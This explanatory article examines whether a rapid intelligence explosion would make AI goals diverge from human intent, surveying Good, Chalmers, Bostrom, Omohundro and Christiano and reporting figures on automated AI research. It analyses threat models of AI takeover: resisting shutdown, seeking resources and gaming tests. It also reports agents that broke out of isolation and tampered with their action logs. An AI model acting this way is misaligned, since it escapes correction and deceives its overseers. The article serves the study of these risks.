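# Rapid capability gain and the divergence of AI goals from human intent

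## The question and the terms it needs

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI systems themselves, that would fit years of advances into months or less. Goal divergence is the gap between what an AI system pursues and what people intended it to pursue. Many arguments that advanced AI could end in catastrophe depend on both. Researchers disagree about how closely the two are connected. Some think a rapid rise in capability would itself cause a system's goals to diverge from human intent, while others think these are separate problems whose worst case is both happening together.

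The passage that named the intelligence explosion already contains both ideas. I. J. Good (1966), a British statistician whose paper later writers usually date to 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

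Before the condition, Good discusses only speed and what the machine can do. The condition introduces what the machine would try to do, and Good gives no argument in the passage that an ultraintelligent machine would meet it or fail it. The condition is also modest, because it requires the machine to cooperate only on its own control and not to share human purposes.

Later writers often leave the condition out. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did much of the early work on AI risk, ends its quotation just before the condition. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), ends its quotation a sentence earlier. A Gizmodo article noted this habit and pointed to a second neglected line, the paper's opening, where Good wrote that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent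 machine". So Good wanted the machine to be built early as well as to be docile.

Good had made the same distinction some years earlier in a lecture at IBM. In that lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one, and left open whether it would lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He said that it mattered to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Alan Turing had distinguished less carefully between what machines could do and what they would aim at. In the lines from 1951 that Muehlhauser (2012) quotes in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Turing expects thinking machines soon to "outstrip our feeble powers" and therefore, at some stage, to take control, but he includes no premise about their aims.

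### Three claims and four combinations

Arguments about AI risk often combine three claims: that capability will rise fast, that the goals of AI systems will diverge from human intent, and that the divergence will do great harm. Each needs its own evidence. Rapidly rising test scores support the first claim but have no bearing on the second. To learn about a system's goals, people have to observe it in a situation where the intended goal and a different goal would lead to different behaviour. A chatbot with a slight preference for long answers has a divergent goal but endangers nobody. Whether divergence does harm depends on how large the gap is, how much the system can affect, and whether people notice in time to correct it.

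Arguments that link these claims often rely on two philosophical theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so high capability does not guarantee good aims. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and survival, which would make many kinds of divergence harmful in similar ways.

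Rapid capability gain can also cause harm without misaligned goals. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways an explosion could raise the risks from advanced AI. Capabilities could outrun society's capacity to adapt, people could lose oversight and control of the systems, and checks on power within and between states could erode. Misaligned systems contribute directly to the loss of control, but the other two could happen even if every system did exactly what its operators asked.

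Fast or slow growth can go with either kind of goal, which gives four combinations.

| | Goals match intent | Goals diverge from intent |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow growth** | A translation program gets a little better each year at what its users want, which is accurate translation. | A video site's recommender gets a little better each year at keeping people watching, when its designers wanted to show them videos they would value. |
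| **Fast growth** | AI systems do a decade of drug research in a year and produce the medicines that doctors asked for. | Coding systems build far abler coding systems within months, and all of them aim at passing tests, when their developers wanted working software. |

Both distinctions are matters of degree, and the cases in the left column can still be dangerous. For example, a state could order a perfectly obedient system to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. Slow capability growth doesn't make a divergent goal harmless either. It gives people years to notice the problem, but the owner of a recommender that holds users' attention and earns money may have little desire to fix it.

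The case at the bottom right most worries people who write about AI catastrophe, and its likelihood depends on how fast growth and divergence are related. To illustrate, suppose someone gives a 30% chance to very fast growth and a 30% chance to serious divergence. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 9%. If fast growth always brought divergence, the chance of both would be 30%. If fast growth instead made divergence less likely, say because more capable systems understood instructions better, the chance of both would be below 9%.

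### Capability, alignment and two ways to go wrong

Capability is how well a system can achieve results across tasks, whatever its goals. Alignment is how closely those goals match what its developers and users intend. People often blur the two by calling a system "good", which can mean either. Suppose a coding assistant hands over a program that does not work. The problem may have been beyond its capability, or it may have been able to write a working program but produced one that only looked finished, in which case its goal diverged from the user's. The broken program may be identical in both cases. One way to tell them apart is to change the system's incentives, for example by checking its work more strictly, and see whether it then writes a working program.

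Saying that a system "pursues" something assumes that its behaviour is goal-directed. Behaviour is goal-directed when an observer can predict it best by supposing that the system picks actions for their expected effect on some outcome. This definition leaves open whether the system has desires or any inner life. Some systems have only habits, which may look like pursuit of a goal in familiar settings but not in others.

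A company might train a coding system by trial and error. The system writes a program and earns a reward when the program passes a set of automatic tests. The developers want software that works, but they cannot measure that directly, so they use the test result as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want.

Suppose first that the tests are weak. The task is to write a function that sorts lists of numbers, but the tests always use the same five lists. The system could write a real sorting function, or it could store the five correct answers and return whichever one fits. Both programs earn the full reward, but the second is useless for any other list. This is a misspecified objective, which means the training target fails to capture what people wanted, so meeting it fully can give a bad result.

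Now suppose that the company repairs the tests so that they generate fresh lists on every run and the system cannot alter them. Stored answers fail, and for practical purposes only working code earns the reward. The training target is now correct, but it fits at least two goals, "write code that works" and "make the tests pass". Both goals lead to the same program in every training task, so the reward cannot favour one over the other. Then a customer uses the system on an old project with three weak tests. A system that learned to write working code still does so, but one that learned to make tests pass satisfies the three tests and leaves the software broken. The second system has a misgeneralised goal, which is a goal learned under a correct target that matches the target in training but departs from it in new situations.

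A practical way to tell the two failures apart is to check how the training signal would have scored the bad output. The weak tests would have given the stored answers full marks, which indicates a misspecified objective, while the repaired tests would have failed the customer's broken software, which indicates a misgeneralised goal. A misspecified objective calls for a better measure. A misgeneralised goal calls for training situations in which the rival goals lead to different behaviour, or for some way to look inside the system and see which goal it learned. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because someone could argue that the target was always "pass the tests" and was therefore wrong from the start for any project with poor tests. Judging the target by the scores it gave in training settles most such cases, but not all.

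Optimisation pressure is how hard a system or a training process searches for outcomes that score well on its objective. When the pressure is low, a flaw in the objective can go unexploited for a long time. A process that tries ten programs against the weak tests may never find the trick of storing answers, but one that tries a million probably will. Greater capability can therefore expose an existing flaw without any change to the objective.

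### Self-improvement, and two meanings of the phrase

A successor is a later AI system that an earlier one helped to design, train or test. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which in turn help to build better ones, with or without humans taking part. This is Ord's usage, and it includes cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the phrase more narrowly in *When AI builds itself*, to mean a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. It adds that "we are not there yet". Some public disagreement over whether recursive self-improvement has begun is therefore about definitions, since it has begun in Ord's sense but not in Anthropic's.

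An intelligence explosion is one possible result of recursive self-improvement, in which progress accelerates until years of progress take only months. Chan and colleagues focus on a version driven by software alone. Better AI systems add to the research workforce, which then produces still better systems. A company can put an improved system to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. Diminishing returns, shortages of computing power or data, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs of three months or more all slow the loop. Growth equations can express the balance between this feedback and the limits on it.

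The loop can also pass goals from one system to the next. If the company in the example lets its test-passing system write the tests for its successor, a flaw in the first system can shape the training of the second. A different worry, which Nate Soares of MIRI named the sharp left turn, is that capabilities will suddenly extend to new domains and alignment will not.

### How far AI research is automated

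In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February. The figure uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale's levels, which run from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and Anthropic found no area that had reached AL5.

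Claude agents did the rating, so the company's own product graded its own contribution. *Inteligența artificială își face urmași. Cât contribuie AI la construcția noilor variante* (Vlădescu, 2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that one agent searched internal messages and documents and picked out about 15,000 research activities, a second investigated how each was done, and a third placed it on the scale. The index also counts shares of work, so a system could lead a quarter of the tasks without adding a quarter of the progress. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports Anthropic's rough estimate that safety took about 6% of the computing power for AI research in a sample week in July, and about 12% for research that AI carried out itself. The company called these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it served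 safety and capability equally.

The pace of progress is a different quantity. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling, or two years' worth of progress in one, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it. In its August risk report, the company put the acceleration below a factor of 2. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that later estimates rose from at least 1.5 in the September system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in a later card and about 1.9 in November.

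The November figure came from METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, that it falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment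 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

In informal polls and interviews, employees with access to the company's most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This is compatible with a twofold gain in pace, which is a different measure, because a researcher who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for experiments and training runs to finish.

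Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold depends partly on what counts as evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed it, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the company based this statement on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had judged, while acknowledging uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

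A doubling is well short of an explosion, which would compress years into months. It also doesn't establish whether the loop can sustain itself, since the pace could double once and then hold steady. Chan and colleagues judged in September that productivity gains from automation were not yet high enough to set off an explosion, but that newer systems were probably approaching that level. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) had warned in March that the existing data, mostly from benchmarks, may not reflect automation in practice or show whether it speeds up capabilities more than safety.

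On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to in the near future. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, reports that he announced two steps at the same time. Anthropic moved the start of its next large training run from November to January. It also will not use any model that advances the frontier for research meant to make future models more capable until 14 days after training that model, though work on alignment and security is exempt. The commentary objects that Anthropic alone decides which research is restricted and which is exempt.

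## Whether an intelligence explosion is dangerous in itself

The standard argument for expecting an intelligence explosion has no premise about the new systems' goals. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) breaks Good's reasoning into three steps. People will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human. That AI will lead to AI more intelligent than any human, which will lead to AI as far beyond the brightest person as that person is beyond a mouse. Each step holds only if no "defeater" prevents it, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop.

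An intelligence explosion depends on design ability. Suppose people have a design ability of 100 and can build a machine with 110, and that any gain in design ability brings at least a proportional gain in the machines a designer can build. The first machine can then build one with 121, which can build one with 133, and design ability will have grown a hundredfold within 49 generations. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such returns would last that long, but even if they do, the calculation covers only design ability. Other abilities rise with it only if they correlate with it, and David Chalmers says how far they do is an open question. He allows that happiness might also explode if the designers chose to create happy systems.

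Good goals might pass down through every generation of AI systems or disappear in the first. Both outcomes are consistent with Chalmers's premises, so an intelligence explosion does not entail that AI goals diverge from human intent. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes the favourable case, in which designers build a system that stably pursues the goal they chose, and greater intelligence makes it better at pursuing that goal.

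Chalmers also describes how goals could affect the speed of an intelligence explosion. He thinks the most likely obstacle to an explosion is a lack of motivation, in people or in the machines themselves, since an AI might decline to build a successor that would not serve its interests. Designers could therefore give early systems a strong aversion to creating others, then study those early systems before deciding whether to go further. Chalmers calls this a "cautious intelligence explosion" and admits that it is far from foolproof. It would also require designers to have already given the first systems at least one value they intended.

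### The classic argument in five premises

To connect an intelligence explosion to catastrophe, writers on AI risk added claims about goals. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, supplied most of these claims between 2007 and 2014. Their work supports the following list, though none of them gives it in exactly this form.

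1. AI systems will become far better than people at achieving goals.
2. Intelligence does not settle what a system's final goals are.
3. Unless designers specify goals accurately, which is very hard, the systems' goals will differ from what people want.
4. Most final goals give a capable system reason to gather resources and to avoid shutdown.
5. Capability will rise too fast for people to notice mistakes and correct them.

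The conclusion is that AI systems will compete with people for resources and control, and will win. Yudkowsky's similar list in *Five Theses, Two Lemmas, and a Couple of Strategic Implications* (2013) combines an intelligence explosion with orthogonality, instrumental convergence and two claims about how complex and fragile human values are.

These writers differ most about speed. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's 2008 premise that self-improvement, once critical, reaches superintelligence within "weeks or less". Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes, hours or days. Chalmers requires only that each step follow the last "within decades". An explosion on Chalmers's terms could therefore leave people decades to find and repair a bad goal, while Bostrom's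 fast takeoff would leave them days at most.

The list also presupposes that the systems have goals at all. Chalmers adopts this as a working assumption but concedes that it may be a kind of anthropomorphism.

### If AI never far surpasses people

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, rejects predictions of superintelligence on empirical grounds. He wrote in November 2025 that no system had shown sustained, autonomous self-improvement and that humans had conceived every major architectural advance since 2023. He also argued that returns were falling. By his figures, annual research spending grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. MMLU is a poor measure of falling returns because scores cannot exceed 100, so gains have to shrink as scores approach that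 limit. METR later found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled. His point about autonomy has held up better, since people still supervise the research.

If El Louadi is right about the future as well, people will be able to outthink any AI whose goals diverge from theirs. They could still suffer badly if they had given such a system great authority. Luuk treats control, meaning the actions a system has the permission and the means to carry out, as a source of impact separate from intelligence. A mediocre program with the wrong goal and full control of a power grid could black out a city. People should therefore be careful about what they connect a flawed system to, but that is true of conventional software too and gives no reason to expect humanity to lose control of its future.

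### Whether intelligence settles goals

Bostrom, who named the orthogonality thesis, uses "intelligence" in it to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A system can use this skill to find the best way to count the grains of sand on a beach or to cure a disease, and the skill does not determine which goal it pursues. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, such as a very simple system that may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, or a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long.

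The thesis concerns what is possible and gives no probability that a real system's goals will diverge. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not follow that designers could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal they liked. The thesis only removes one reason for complacency, the hope that a machine intelligent enough to take over the world would also be wise enough not to want to.

Some moral realists, who believe that moral facts exist independently of anyone's opinions, hope that more intelligent machines would also be more moral. Chalmers presents the dispute as one between David Hume, for whom a being could be fully rational and still have arbitrary values, and Immanuel Kant, for whom some values are more rational than others and a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right and rationality grows with intelligence, an intelligence explosion would also bring a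 "morality explosion". Chalmers leans towards Hume but says he cannot be certain.

Bostrom's answer does not depend on Hume being right. An agent might grasp a moral truth and be somewhat motivated by it, yet have a stronger competing desire. It might also plan superbly but lack whatever faculty moral understanding requires. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly. Similarly, a machine could be very powerful without being fully rational in the philosopher's sense.

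A second problem for the realist's hope is that a morally perfect machine might not do what people intended. Chalmers notes that, on the Kantian view, a sufficiently intelligent system might reject its predecessors' values as irrational, which would make later systems harder to constrain. If the builders of the first system wanted something unjust, a successor that discovered the moral truth would diverge from their intent. Even decent builders might dislike the result. Chalmers thinks there is a case that replacing humans with more intelligent beings would be objectively good, though plausibly bad for the humans.

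Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022) that the classic argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. In the claim that AI will reach superintelligence and escape human control, the word means general intelligence, the broad kind that people have, which includes the ability to reflect on one's own goals. In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. The conclusion does not follow if the word changes meaning between the premises, and Müller and Cannon think at least one premise is false if it doesn't. They still think badly designed or badly used AI could do very significant damage, but for reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

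A defender can reply that instrumental intelligence may be enough for both premises. Designing a better AI system, breaking into a computer and persuading an official are all means-ends tasks. Chalmers's version of the explosion argument needs only some capacity that amplifies itself, and he accepts behaviour as the measure of it. Being able to question a goal also doesn't imply a tendency to give it up. A mother can wonder why she loves her children without loving them any less. The objection would succeed if the final stage of reaching superintelligence required a kind of reflection that reliably improves an agent's goals, but nobody has shown that it does.

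If intelligence did make goals good, the danger would come from systems capable enough to do great harm but not yet intelligent enough to have good goals. A fast explosion would then be safer than a slow one, because such systems would exist for less time.

### From possible divergence to likely divergence

The claim that divergence is likely rests on how hard it is to specify what people want. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) consider the proposal that programmers make an AI want what people want before it improves itself beyond their control. They object that human values are complex and difficult to specify, citing thought experiments from moral philosophy and evidence from psychology and neuroeconomics. Yudkowsky adds that a nearly correct goal may be worth very little. He compares it to dialling nine of the ten digits of a phone number correctly,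 which does not reach someone 90% similar to the intended person.

A goal can be dangerous without being hostile. Chalmers gives the example of a system that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence, in which case "we cannot expect humans to survive in the long run". Like the phone number example, this one assumes that a small omission in a goal leads to a large loss. That is plausible for a system that pursues its goal with enormous power and few constraints, but much less plausible for one that makes modest changes and stops when someone complains.

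Many of the early discussions also pictured programmers writing a goal directly into a machine. Chalmers did consider machines that learn their values, and he expected less control over them because designers would set only the starting point, the learning method and the rewards. Developers train current language models on human writing and human judgements, so nobody has to write down a complete theory of value first. This training may also give more capable models a better grasp of what people mean, but a system that understands what people want will not necessarily pursue it.

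El Louadi claims that standard techniques have reduced measured rates of catastrophic failure by orders of magnitude, year after year. If so, that is evidence against the view that AI systems cannot be given accurate goals, though it comes from systems whose work people can still check. He argues less convincingly that sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them when they are wrong, is a sign of excessive deference and therefore evidence against dangerous goals. But if developers wanted accurate answers and got agreeable ones, the system departs from their intent, even if only mildly.

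If designers learn to specify goals accurately, no system will work against its developers' intentions, and the argument that AI will take over fails even if the whole intelligence explosion takes a weekend. But the systems would still carry out whatever their developers intend, which could harm everyone else.

### Resources and shutdown

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that a system with a divergent goal is unlikely to be harmless, even if the goal sounds innocent. His best-known example is a chess-playing robot. Its goal does not involve people, but it cannot win games while it is switched off and it plays better with more computing power, so without special precautions it would resist shutdown and try to spread to other machines. Omohundro calls such tendencies drives and expects almost all advanced systems to have them unless designers explicitly counteract them.

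Omohundro (2007) argued in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* that repeated self-improvement leads systems to converge on the architecture of a rational economic agent, and that they then show drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. If he is right, self-improvement makes a flawed system more dangerous without changing its goal, because the system gets better at pursuing the goal it already has.

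Bostrom turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis. He claims only that many intelligent agents will probably share certain intermediate aims, and he lists survival, preserving their goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and he points out that people with all sorts of aims file tax returns without having a drive to do it.

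The argument that a machine would seek unlimited resources is the least obvious, and Bostrom supports it with the example of a machine built to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, the machine could use more resources to check repeatedly that there were 32 and that each met the specification. Each check would add less than the one before, but the machine would have a reason to continue as long as it gave up nothing it valued by using the extra resources and expected no greater benefit from any other action.

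Bostrom gives the example of a system that values only the digits of pi. It cooperates with people for as long as cooperation yields more digits, but once it expects more digits from destroying the human species, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn". Bostrom says this holds only under certain conditions. Expansion may not be worth the effort for a system that lacks the technology to acquire and use resources easily, and a system with rivals of similar strength may find that they have already claimed what it wants. He also says that the strategic considerations among several superintelligences are complicated in ways nobody fully understands. The same final goal may therefore give a weak system no reason to compete with people and a strong one plenty of reason, so good behaviour in a weak system is poor evidence of how a much stronger one would act.

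In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test how much of this holds for an agent whose desires are unknown. He imagined drawing the agent's desires at random and asked whether rationality alone would favour some kinds of choice. He found that the agent would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving its own desires, and towards choices that keep more options open later. He did not find a bias towards the other aims on Bostrom's list, and he concluded that the results support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

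Simple cases show why such biases appear and how large they can be. Suppose an agent can take outcome A now or wait and then choose between B and C. If its desires are random, each of the three is equally likely to be its favourite, so it prefers to wait two times out of three. With ten outcomes available later, it prefers to wait ten times out of eleven. The bias against chance is weaker. Suppose the agent can choose either of two certain outcomes or a coin toss between two others. The value of the coin toss is the average of two random values, so it tends towards the middle of the range. If the values follow a bell curve, the coin toss is the best choice about 30% of the time, and each certain outcome about 35%.

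Bostrom's defenders can use the preference for later options to defend part of what Gallow rejects. An agent that has shut down makes no further choices, and money and computing power usually give a running agent more choices. Alexander Turner and colleagues have proved related theorems about when optimal behaviour tends to seek power. But nobody builds a system by picking its desires at random. Training could produce desires that favour resources far more strongly than random desires would, or desires such as deference to people that favour them less, and we cannot tell which from a result about random desires.

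Without instrumental convergence, divergence from human intent would not be enough to show that an AI was dangerous. A machine whose only goal was to calculate pi might waste its developers' money without endangering anyone. People would have to examine each divergent goal to see whether it conflicted with their interests. An automated weapon's goal might, but a poor translation program's probably would not.

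### Harm under slow growth

The premise about speed rules out correction, but Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, argued in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) that divergence could be dangerous even if growth were slow. He described two slower ways failure could happen, and thought it probably would not follow the familiar picture in which a powerful AI surprises its creators and quickly seizes control.

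The first begins with the use of measurable proxies for goals that are hard to measure, since machine learning is good at producing results that people can measure. A police force that wants fewer crimes might ask AI systems to lower the number of reported crimes, and an investor who wants real control over resources might ask for higher profits on paper. At first people notice the difference and improve the measures. As the systems grow more capable and the economy becomes harder to follow, people find it harder to tell whether an improved measure reflects an improvement in the world. Institutions continue to hit their targets while people gradually lose influence over where society is going. This can happen without any single system seizing power, and there may be no identifiable date when control was lost.

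Christiano's other account is closer to the classic argument. Training may happen to produce systems that seek influence, because such systems have good reason to perform well in training. They would behave well as long as doing so served them. Society would come to depend on them over years, until a war, natural disaster or other shock set off a chain of failures among automated systems that people could no longer do without, and people suddenly lost control.

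Both accounts are scenarios, not forecasts with measured inputs. The one about proxies has the more familiar basis, since managing schools and hospitals through targets already distorts them. Institutions also revise bad targets, sometimes successfully, so the danger depends largely on whether people's ability to judge results falls behind the systems' ability to produce results that look good. Slow growth helps only if people use the time to get better at judging results. Christiano thought both problems would be worse if progress were fast.

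The economist Robin Hanson is more optimistic about ordinary institutions. He compares the arrival of advanced AI to the succession of human generations, in which laws and contracts give the old some security even though the young become stronger and have different values. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answers that the gap in power would be far larger with AI. Humans might have too little to offer in exchange, and much stronger systems might have little reason to respect human law. He points to what happened when invading societies met indigenous ones. His answer is strongest if the gap opens suddenly. If it opens slowly, people can bargain for longer and write the rules while they still have the power to enforce them.

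Rapid growth in intelligence also need not mean rapid growth in power. Luuk simulated agents that search for new technology by testing one hypothesis after another. A more intelligent agent chooses better hypotheses, but its tests take as long as any other agent's. If an agent recognises the best hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random from a pool in which a share r is useful, its chance of a useful pick is β + (1 − β)r. An agent with β = 0.9 therefore succeeds at most nine times as fast as one with β = 0.1, however rare useful hypotheses are. Even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed about 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in physical experiments, compared with 9.4 when they were fast. Adding ten points at which an agent had to wait for authorisation reduced the stronger agent's advantage in the fast setting from 8.6 times to 2.8.

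The ceiling of nine follows from the assumption that intelligence improves only the choice of what to test. A far more intelligent agent might invent quicker tests or learn more from each one. Luuk also accepts that purely digital fields, where tests take almost no time, offer much less protection. His results support the narrower point that people may have time to react to a system's actions even if they had no time to react to its growth.

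In accounts like these, the speed premise matters less than it does in the classic argument. Fast growth removes opportunities for correction and makes a divergent goal more likely to do irreversible harm. It could also make goals diverge more. Chalmers imagines a crisis in which saving the world requires a powerful successor at once, "with no time to get its values just right". Competition between companies could create the same pressure, even with lower stakes.

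### Dangers that need no divergent goals

The three routes to harm that Chan and colleagues describe each cover several kinds of event, only some of which need divergent goals.

| Route | Example | Does it need divergent goals? |
|---|---|---|
| Society falls behind | An attacker uses AI to design a virus, which spreads faster than anyone can make and deliver a vaccine. | No |
| Society falls behind | AI takes over work faster than people can move into other jobs. | No |
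| Oversight is lost | Researchers stop doing the work themselves and lose the skill to find faults in it. | No, although the harm depends on there being faults |
| Oversight is lost | An AI system corrupts the training of its successor to serve its own aims. | Yes |
| Checks on power erode | A state turns a modest military lead into a decisive one. | No |
| Checks on power erode | People with secret access to a powerful system use it to manipulate key decision-makers. | No |

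The loss of oversight is the hardest to classify. People can lose the ability to check AI research simply because they hand over more of the work for convenience and get out of practice. This does little damage if the systems have the goals their developers intended, but could be disastrous otherwise. Fast automation therefore makes divergence harder to detect even when it doesn't cause it. Chan and colleagues illustrate the next stage, in which systems act outside their limits, with an incident in July 2026. During a security test, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another coordinated, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

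Society can fall behind because AI does not speed up attack and defence equally. In computer security, both sides can work at machine speed. In biology, AI might help design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus then copies itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to one person at a time. Society can also fall behind if a model that is good at biology arrives before adequate safeguards against misuse.

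Better alignment could make the concentration of power worse. Someone who wants to seize a state has always needed soldiers and officials, who may refuse to help. Chan and colleagues warn that automating key state functions could reduce the need for their cooperation. A system that reliably did what its operator asked would be more useful to such a person than one with aims of its own. Rival states might anticipate this and threaten or attack the leader in AI before its advantage became decisive, so even the prospect of an intelligence explosion could cause a war.

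*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues against the common view that everything depends on alignment. It imagines the century from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. If everything had sped up equally, history would have taken the same course in less time, but human thought and political institutions would not have kept up. For decision-makers, the effect would resemble living through the actual century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The paper does not claim that fast progress would be worse on balance, since it would also bring medical cures and material abundance much sooner.

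Chan and colleagues likewise treat these harms as uncertain. AI may become superhuman in fields such as mathematics long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society some warning. Experiments and supply chains could slow the development of new technology, AI could speed up safety research, and competitors could catch up quickly enough to preserve a balance of power.

Aligned AI could help with many of these problems once it exists, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* identifies some that must be addressed sooner. New weapons might be developed before aligned AI exists. An agreement to share power after an intelligence explosion also has to be in place before the explosion begins, because a party that already has a decisive lead would have little reason to sign.

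## How greater capability might produce goal-directed behaviour

The classic argument assumes that advanced AI systems will have goals, and Chalmers conceded that this assumption may be anthropomorphic. A system without goals can still malfunction, but it won't work around the people who try to correct it. If greater capability tends to bring goal-directed behaviour, rapid capability gain would produce systems whose goals could diverge from human intent, though it would not determine what those goals are. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms by which capability could produce goal-directed behaviour, and evidence against one does little to weaken the case for the others.

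### Inconsistent preferences and the money pump

One account starts from the way an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose money. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar to swap any item for one it prefers. If it starts with A, a trader can offer it C for A and a dollar, and it will accept because it prefers C to A. The trader then offers B for C and a dollar, and finally A for B and a dollar. After three swaps the agent has A again and has lost three dollars. The trader can repeat this until the agent runs out of money, so philosophers call this a money pump.

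An agent that ranked A above B and B above C would have refused the first offer. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern extended this idea of consistency to gambles. They proved that if an agent can compare every pair of options, has no circular preferences, and meets two further conditions on how it treats probabilities, it behaves as if it had a utility function. This function gives each outcome a number, and the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. For example, if it assigns 10 to a holiday, 4 to a book and 0 to nothing, it will choose a 50% chance of the holiday, which averages 5, over a guaranteed book.

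The argument about AI includes the further claim that a competent agent would notice when its preferences left it worse off and would correct them. People would be unlikely to find an inconsistency that a much more intelligent system had missed, so the system would appear to them to be maximising something. A powerful maximiser with a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied that maximising some utility function is trivial. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates his reasoning as two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. The first premise is easy to prove, because for any agent we can define a function that gives 1 to the action it would actually take after each possible history and 0 to every other action. The agent then earns the maximum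 possible at every step. A robot that only twitches maximises such a function, but it has no aim that anyone could frustrate. Shah does expect people to build goal-directed systems, but he denies that the theorem gives a reason to expect it.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the weaker claim that coherence pushes agents towards goal-directed behaviour if they already have some preferences about outcomes. Whenever such an agent drops a preference that conflicts with the others, more of its behaviour serves the ones that remain.

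It is less clear why the victim of a money pump would want to change. By its own preferences, each swap was worth at least the dollar it paid. Losing three dollars gives it a reason to change only if it also cares how much money it has at the end. The argument therefore needs the premise that the agent cares about outcomes, which does not follow from consistency alone.

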